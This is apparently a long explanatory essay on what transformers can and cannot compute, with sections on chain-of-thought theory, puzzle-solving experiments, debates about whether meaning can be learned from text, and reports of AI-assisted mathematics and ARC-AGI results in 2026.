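In addition to the limits that all computers share, a transformer is limited to a fixed number of sequential steps before each token, however hard the question is. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what this prevents it from computing, and how much of that it can compute if it writes out its reasoning first.

### A fixed number of rounds

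Each layer of a transformer runs attention and the calculations that follow it for every position in the text at the same time, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. But each layer needs the output of the one below, so the layers run in sequence. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work before its next token, whether somebody has asked for the capital of France or the result of a long calculation. A longer question takes more work in total because it has more positions, but the extra work happens within the same 80 rounds.

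In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are, roughly, the problems that enough workers could finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The formal definition uses circuits of simple gates, including threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. The circuit's depth must stay the same as the input grows, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Checking whether most voters said yes is in TC⁰, since one threshold gate can do it.

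The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption is loose enough to cover real models, which use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so more exact arithmetic wouldn't remove the limit. The theorem concerns exact solutions for inputs that are "large enough", so it doesn't rule out a model solving short problems or getting most of the long ones right.

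### Five balls and a long list of swaps

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example of a problem that may lie outside TC⁰. Five balls stand in a row, a text lists swaps between them, and the task is to work out where each ball ends up.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
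| Positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

Tracking the order of five balls takes little memory. There are only 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough to record the current one, as *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) points out. The task is difficult because each swap acts on the result of all the earlier ones. To tell whether a light switch has ended up where it started, you only need to know whether the number of flips is even. With swaps, the order also matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, but doing the same swaps in reverse order gives C A B.

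Combining swaps in pairs is still faster than going one swap at a time. The first round works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers in a finished model is fixed.

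A fixed network must therefore fail on long enough lists, unless some cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds. Such shortcuts exist for four balls, but most theorists believe there are none for five. The problems that pairing-up circuits can solve, with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, form a class called NC¹. David Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in this class, so a shortcut for five balls would give a shortcut for everything in NC¹, including Merrill and colleagues' other examples, such as following chess moves in a certain notation.

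The claim that no such shortcut exists is an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that it is not even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length). For networks that answer at once, the swaps are therefore a barrier in principle only if the conjecture is true.

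It is also unclear how long a list must be before the barrier matters. If one round of pairing up took four layers, a model with 80 layers could handle a million swaps, far more than a user would type. But a model may not learn that method in training. When Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on a version of the problem, transformers needed more layers as the lists got longer. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries its state forward, needed only one. The theory predicts this result, but the transformers also needed more layers for a comparison problem that TC⁰ circuits can solve. Some of their difficulty must therefore have had another cause, perhaps that a shortcut existed but was hard to learn. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against using the theorem to explain errors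 on lists of ordinary length.

### What writing things down changes

If the model can write "C B A D E" after the first swap, reread it, apply the second swap and write the new order, each swap becomes one easy step. Every token it writes goes back through all the layers, so the number of rounds of computation grows with the amount of writing. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 letters, which fits easily in a context window. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) trained transformers on rearrangements of five objects, with these intermediate orders as the chain of thought. Without the chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five.

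A year after their first theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. Writing t tokens is enough for a transformer to solve any problem the machine can solve in t steps. The machine, in turn, needs at most roughly t² steps to solve any problem in CoT(t).

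| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Hardly more |
| About n | Any task with a fixed number of possible states, including the swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last row covers a great deal, including finding a route through a network and solving systems of linear equations.

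The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. The transformer uses its own text as the tape. For each step of the machine, it writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position. Attention then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

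This proof needs slight changes to the usual design and an idealised kind of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives none to the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited writing. Both results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. However much a model writes, it can't solve undecidable problems such as the halting problem. Even a polynomial amount of writing can be impractical, since n² is 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens.

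The number of tokens needed supports the sceptics' earlier objection to having a model with fixed weights simulate another learner in its notes. If the learner had a million weights and changed each weight a million times, writing one token per change would take a trillion tokens.

### More rounds without more words

A model can also get extra rounds from more layers, without writing anything. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can do this kind of tracking if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This matches the pairing-up method, where doubling the list's length adds only one round. In the paper's experiments, the depth networks needed was close to what the theory predicted.

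Another option is looping, or running the text through the same layers several times. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes this as separating the amount of computation from the number of weights. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. When the number of iterations grows only logarithmically, looping can do more than chain of thought. A loop updates every position at once, so ten rounds of combining swaps in pairs can handle a thousand swaps, whereas ten written tokens add almost nothing.

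These results again concern what a model with suitable weights could do. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a November survey, calls for experiments to test whether trained models recover the step-by-step methods in the proofs. The evidence that trained models reason silently is mixed so far. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that looped language models often settle towards a fixed state, or go through much the same stages as an ordinary network.

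### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published experiments that many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
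- **Checker Jumping.** Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

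Claude solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks (31 moves), but the models' performance began to collapse at seven or eight (127 or 255 moves). With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves. In River Crossing, performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, which need just 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure made almost no difference.

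The theorems about depth can't explain this, because the models did write out their reasoning. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,600 tokens, well under the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the experiment. River Crossing has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, but the researchers tested such cases and counted them as failures. The largest Hanoi puzzles wouldn't fit within the output limit, and one model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

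Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and the revised Apple paper leaves out those cases and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Output limits don't explain the main result, since he concedes that the collapse came well before models reached them. The program doesn't settle much either. Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably seen it in training, and that the paper was meant to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A model that writes the program evidently knows the procedure in some form, but may still be unable to follow it for 255 moves.

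In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time, so output length was not a problem, but the model still failed at about eight disks and above. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller puzzle has far fewer valid solutions, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

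### Why the collapse looks so sudden

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They argue that a model following a real procedure should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop is a sign of "brittle, heuristic" methods.

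Their own formula undermines that argument. Like LeCun's, it multiplies the chances of getting each step right, and in Tower of Hanoi each extra disk roughly doubles the number of steps. A model that used exactly the same method throughout and got each step right 99.7% of the time would solve five disks in 91% of attempts, eight disks in 46% and ten disks in 5%.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either. At a constant rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves with ten disks as with 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten and sometimes failed within 50 with 12. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at eight disks when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of tokens.

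Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a better explanation for models' failures on Checker Jumping. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. At most positions the models almost always chose the right move, but at a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix such consistent mistakes. Voting worked in the million-step run described earlier because the puzzle was Tower of Hanoi, where errors are rare at every step.

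To address this, they had the model plan eight moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, so that a bad move could become apparent, and then combined the votes from overlapping plans. With 17 checkers of each colour, a puzzle of 323 moves, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 0% with simple voting to 80%. The models the Apple team tested had failed at four of each colour, or 24 moves, but they were older and worked without step-by-step help. Different models also struggled with different positions, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be inherent in the puzzle.

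These tests all used models from before the second half of 2026, so current models may get further before they collapse. The barrier for the older models was partly due to the method, since a different procedure removed much of it without changing the weights.

### A proof about a slightly different machine

In 2022, one could reasonably conclude from the first theorem that a transformer can't keep track of five balls indefinitely. That conclusion didn't extend to chatbots, which differ only in that they can reread what they have written. Merrill and Sabharwal had warned in the same paper that rereading would take a model outside their proof. Models that reason in writing have since proved research-level theorems, as a later section describes.

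A chain of thought is a small addition, like the two marks on the straightedge, but it was enough to remove the limit. The limit still applies when a user demands a one-word answer with no reasoning first. It also applies to each token of a chain of thought, so a model can solve a long problem only if it can break the problem into steps small enough to work out between one token and the next.

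## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Text-only training gives a model only words and their relations to each other. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that such a model can't learn what the words mean, however much text and computation it gets. Only one of the two best-known arguments for this view implies that the model will give bad answers, though people often conflate them.

### A man in a room and an octopus under the sea

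In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes and sends back the shapes the book prescribes. The rules work well enough that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer following the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle used the room to illustrate a broader principle, that programs handle symbols only by their shape and that this can never amount to having thoughts about anything.

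Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), replaced the man with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Later it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it much the same plea.

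Searle grants that the machine answers perfectly but denies that it understands its answers. No test result could count against him, and his argument gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any written task. Bender and Koller, however, argue that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that intention concerns something outside language.

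Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. This challenges the octopus argument but doesn't refute it as stated, because Bender and Koller apply it only to systems trained purely to predict text. They claim, for example, that a model that has only read Java programs can't learn to run one. But they concede that programs often come with tests listing inputs and expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to use these might work out what the code does. Developers now go further by training models with rewards for code that works.

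The octopus is also at a disadvantage to language models because it has read only two people's messages, whereas they have read what millions of people have written about bears, rope and knots. Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But if the octopus could work out from the messages how things on land behave, it could answer messages unlike any it had intercepted.

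*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing if meaning is a link between language and an outside reality, but points out that other mainstream definitions don't require such a link. It also objects to later papers that cite the argument as if it exposed a particular flaw in recent models.

### Does the room understand?

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system, like a computer's processor, and any understanding belongs to the whole room, including its rules and records. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some critics say that his head would then contain a second mind. The philosopher David Cole points out that if somebody asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be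 Searle's. His own ignorance is therefore weak evidence about whether the running program creates understanding. David Chalmers parodies Searle's broader principle that syntax isn't enough to produce meaning. By the same reasoning, following a recipe couldn't produce a crumbly cake, because a recipe is only syntax and syntax isn't crumbly.

Others accept that the room doesn't understand, but argue that a computer could if it were put in a robot with a camera, which would let it connect words with things. Searle objected that the camera would only add a stream of digits to the symbols he already shuffles. If he is right, training a model on images as well as text makes no difference to whether it understands.

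Philosophy Bear, in an essay appended to *Verbal parity*, adds a condition to the whole-room reply. The room understands Chinese if it produces its answers using an internal model of the world, with parts that correspond to parts of the world and affect one another in corresponding ways. A computer that forecasts the weather contains such a model. Philosophy Bear argues that a network could get one from text because relations between words mirror relations between things, so a good enough model of the words is also a model of the world.

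An obvious difficulty with learning meaning from text is that some text is false. Philosophy Bear replies that even in made-up stories most things behave as they do in reality. Characters walk on the floor, for example, unless walking on the ceiling matters to the plot. This is a good answer for fiction, but a less convincing one for mistakes that many people share. True statements tend to agree with one another because they describe one world, and a network can exploit this, but a popular myth is also consistent across thousands of pages. To predict text well, a model has to learn both what is true and what various people say, and nothing in pre-training labels which is which.

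Text also leaves out what everybody knows. Bender and Koller give the example of dogs, which usually have four legs, though writers rarely say so. So the patterns in text match the world only roughly, and Philosophy Bear is too quick to call the two "isomorphic" (identical in structure).

The essay also compares understanding to hearing music. Few people can name a single note, but most can hear how two notes relate. Philosophy Bear thinks that understanding an apple likewise depends on relations between experiences. But a tune has the same intervals in every key, so someone who knows only the intervals can't tell which notes are playing. In the same way, a model might learn how words relate without anything determining which things they stand for.

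### Game boards inside networks

Researchers can test whether prediction produces internal models. Philosophy Bear cites a GPT-2 model that tracked the pieces in chess after training only on written moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network trained on Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own.

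Researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, with each move written as one of 60 tokens. They didn't give it the rules or tell it there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them, a network trained on the rest still went wrong only 0.02% of the time.

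To look for a board, they trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. At best it misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They then altered the activity to change the disc the probe detected on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Measured against the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the alteration and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

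In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network stores the board more simply than this suggested. It represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move, instead of as black or white. Adding a list of numbers to each layer's activity can change how the network represents a square.

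Predicting sequences can therefore produce an internal model that the network uses. But predicting legal moves is weak evidence that the model is complete. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

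Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97% of new journeys, but it didn't have a coherent map. Two routes that reach the same intersection can be continued in the same ways to a given destination, yet the network rarely treated them alike. It scored 0.10 on a measure of this, where a true map scores 1. It also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced about 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

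Another network, trained on random routes through the city, still produced valid routes 93% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns. The variety of its training routes probably helped, but the network was also about 17 times larger and was trained on about 40 times as much text.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks more harshly, against an opponent that always plays legally but picks moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in nearly every game against most networks, including some that had made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games. One of the most robust networks, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in nearly 40% of games, and in 86% when the games opened with 60 random moves. More training data made networks more robust.

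Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that chess networks use the boards that probes find in them. When one type of attack made the networks with the most training data play an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the network had the right position somewhere but played a move that didn't fit it. However, Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, and a network could have used the information in earlier layers. They also didn't test people, and most players would make illegal moves too if they had to work from a list of moves without seeing a board.

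The evidence from full language models is more scattered. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites research showing that Meta's Llama 2 encodes geographic position and calendar time in its internal activity. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models 16 prompts about the same unknown yes-or-no fact, asking for various judgements and decisions. For the most capable models, one number per case, representing the probability the model assigned to the fact, was enough to reconstruct the responses accurately. GPT-4 looked much less coherent in a test by Vafa and colleagues. It solved every fully specified seating puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often allowed different continuations. Newer models may be more coherent, but these two tests are too different to establish a trend.

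### Does training on images help with text?

If text lacks something that only experience can supply, a model that has also seen pictures should do better on text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained matched pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, using 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of text with images. In each pair, one model saw the images and the other saw the same text with meaningless padding in place of the images.

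On plain text, the losses of paired models trained with and without images never differed by more than about 0.13%, and the average difference was close to zero. Their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also similar. In the largest pair, the model that had seen images did better on some spatial problems posed entirely in words, such as navigating and locating objects. Its advantage in geometry and physical common sense was less consistent. Even the largest models used only 3 billion parameters per token, so the result may not hold for much bigger ones. But as compute increased, images became more helpful for predicting the text around them and no more helpful for predicting plain text.

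*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise found that adding images to training barely affects a model's language performance, while adding text improves its performance with images. Images have also helped little when models are trained on only about as much language as a child encounters. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), most BabyLM entries that used images failed to beat the baselines, and training on captions, which are linguistically poor, sometimes made models worse at language.

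Models trained on images seem to use what they learned from them when processing text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, located the direction in a model's internal activity that separates images from text, then removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written directions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions rose by 5.6. This doesn't show that a model needs images to reason about space, because text-only models in the Qwen family already relied on a similar direction. Training on images strengthened it.

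Word ratings offer a more direct sign of missing experience. People can rate how strongly they experience thunder through hearing, or velvet through touch. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that models may struggle to reproduce such ratings, as you'd expect of something that has never heard or touched anything. But it also cites a study in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings improved performance substantially, so the models may already contain some of the information needed.

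### Do a model's words refer to anything?

A text-only model could learn how everything described in English relates to everything else and still not know which things the words stand for. *Language writ large* says that language models completely lack the sensory and bodily grounding that lets people connect words with things. Bender and Koller borrow an illustration from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already knows what some words stand for can learn others from definitions, as Helen Keller did with words for colours, but a text-only model has no such words to start from.

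The opposing view is that a language model's words refer to things for the same reason that many of ours do. People refer to many things they have never encountered or couldn't identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell them apart. A student who knows only Aristotle's name can still ask who he was, because other speakers have passed the name down from people who knew him. A model's use of "elm" also goes back, through its training text, to people who have seen elms, so on this view the word refers to elms even if the model represents trees poorly.

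Opponents can use Putnam too. He argued that a brain isolated in a vat, with a computer feeding it a virtual world, couldn't refer to brains or vats, because its words would have no suitable connection with them. A language model's words are better connected to the world, because they come from people in contact with things. If English speakers had always called beeches "elms", the model would as well. But some philosophers think a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do, and a model may lack that intention. They disagree about whether a model can have such intentions, and its answers won't settle the matter, because both sides can expect the same ones.

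Experiments can test part of this dispute. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They think the model couldn't answer because nothing links the words to the pictures. But if relations between words resemble relations between images closely enough, a model could match the two, much as a codebreaker matches common symbols with common letters. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that text, images, sound and brain activity do share such structure, though they may not share enough of it for a model to pick out a jumping dog.

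Bender and Koller also wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if translation systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages became as accurate as systems trained on paired translations. But they added that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. If they said the same about every task at which a model succeeded, their argument would no longer make a testable prediction and would become Searle's.

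### Which failures should we still expect?

If Searle is right, a model could match people at every written task without understanding anything. That matters for whether models have minds, but it is no barrier to human-level language, which depends only on how well a model responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "real" understanding would then be undetectable and would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues similarly that if concepts learned with and without sensory experience show no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that the experience matters.

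The best-supported claim is that text-only models will be worse than models also trained on images at tracking positions and movements described in words. Wu and colleagues found this difference between otherwise similar models, though only on some spatial tasks. A broader claim is that text-only models will also lack physical common sense, because people seldom write down what everyone can see. Images improved physical common sense less consistently, which is evidence against the broader claim, at least for knowledge that still pictures can supply. Touch and movement might add more, but these experiments didn't include them.

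The failures on taxi detours and unusual chess positions need a different explanation, since a list of legal moves determines the position on the board. Those networks had all the information they needed and still learned unreliable models of the streets and the board. More data made the chess networks more robust, so the problem seems to be at least partly a matter of degree.

If a model trained only on text still has a spatial deficit, its training method could be the barrier, but developers already know how to reduce that barrier by training on images as well, which Zhang and colleagues point out has become standard for large models. Philosophy Bear's Great Palm, which had only text, might have been somewhat worse at following directions across a town than an otherwise identical model also trained on images.

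## Can models handle problems unlike anything in their training?

Images supply some of what text leaves out, but no training set covers every problem people will bring to a model. Sceptics make three different claims about how models handle problems outside their training data, and a result that refutes one claim may not refute the others.

The most sweeping claim is that models can't recombine what they know. On this view, a model that knows how to make pastry and curry couldn't make a curry pie without a recipe, as a cook could. The computer scientist Andrew Ng takes a more moderate view in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He accepts that models generalise enough to help with many kinds of task, but thinks a typical person "can generalize to a far wider range of tasks" after reading vastly less.

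Another claim is that models can't form new concepts. The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that models seem unable to "form new hunches about" information they encounter during use. Some sceptics go further and think models can only rearrange concepts people have already formed.

The last claim is about judgement when work can't be checked automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the agents they tested "lacked the judgment to identify when a problem was adequately solved".

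### Mathematics that nobody had written down

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to describe. If it is true, a known formula gives a very close estimate of the number of primes up to any given size.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Claude failed, but where mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, it raised the figure to 67.2%. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself.

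On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. Maynard may still have been right about the August approaches, since the proof may not use them. But Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

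Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). This phrase leaves open whether he or Claude had the decisive ideas.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It could still mislead people if it proved a slightly different theorem, relied on a hidden assumption or exploited a bug in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out these problems within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them have been proved unable to accept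 a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

Other famous problems were resolved in the same six months. According to Williams, OpenAI announced in May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the Millennium Prize problems. In October it released 706 significant results at once. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July a model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

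A model that could only repeat its training text couldn't have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had published a proof. The claim that models can't recombine what they know is therefore false, at least in mathematics.

But mathematicians had already stated the famous problems precisely, so the models didn't have to decide what to ask. The August result is a partial exception, because Claude was working on the hypothesis when it made progress on a related question. TechSpot quotes Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the full proof, as saying that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

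### Does any of this require new concepts?

Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. Only a new type of mathematics would clearly refute the claim about concepts, because finding a connection could be a very advanced form of recombination.

Nobody can yet tell which of these the proof contains. It was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. Williams expects the search for insights in it to take months. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If his proof is correct, they can compare the ideas in the two proofs. Even if Claude's proof contains a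 new concept, Alpöge may have supplied it.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a good definition of what counts as a new concept. A short program could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which everything with property P also has property Q", and a few might be useful. Sceptics reasonably want more than that. One proposed standard is that a model should produce concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them.

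Researchers have also proposed a version of the earlier linear algebra experiment in which the missing idea is angular momentum and the model gets examples instead of textbooks. But it isn't clear what else they would have to remove from the training text. Physicists now define angular momentum using the cross product, an operation mathematicians developed later, so a model that knew the cross product would have an advantage over the people who first worked out the idea. Most important concepts developed this way, over decades and through many people's work.

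Optimists reply that human creativity is also mostly combination, and that brilliant people have better building blocks and search through the combinations more efficiently. If so, the claim about concepts is about how well models do that search, and the mathematics of 2026 counts heavily against it. The sceptics' standard for scientists is still fair, however, and a checked proof doesn't meet it, because showing that a theorem is true doesn't show how many of its ideas other people will find worth using.

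### Puzzles designed to resist memorising

The ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by François Chollet, test people and machines on problems they haven't seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

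ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

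The higher score is the fairer one to compare with human scores, because people remember their own reasoning while they play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The failures came largely from a memory problem that existing software could fix, rather than from an inability to cope with new situations.

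Astra's way of playing also bears on the dispute over concepts. It turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This is a very small example of inventing a notation for something new, but Astra did it while in use, which Understanding AI doubted models could do.

Some researchers think neural networks need help from a different kind of system to solve unfamiliar problems. For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for short sets of rules that explain a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

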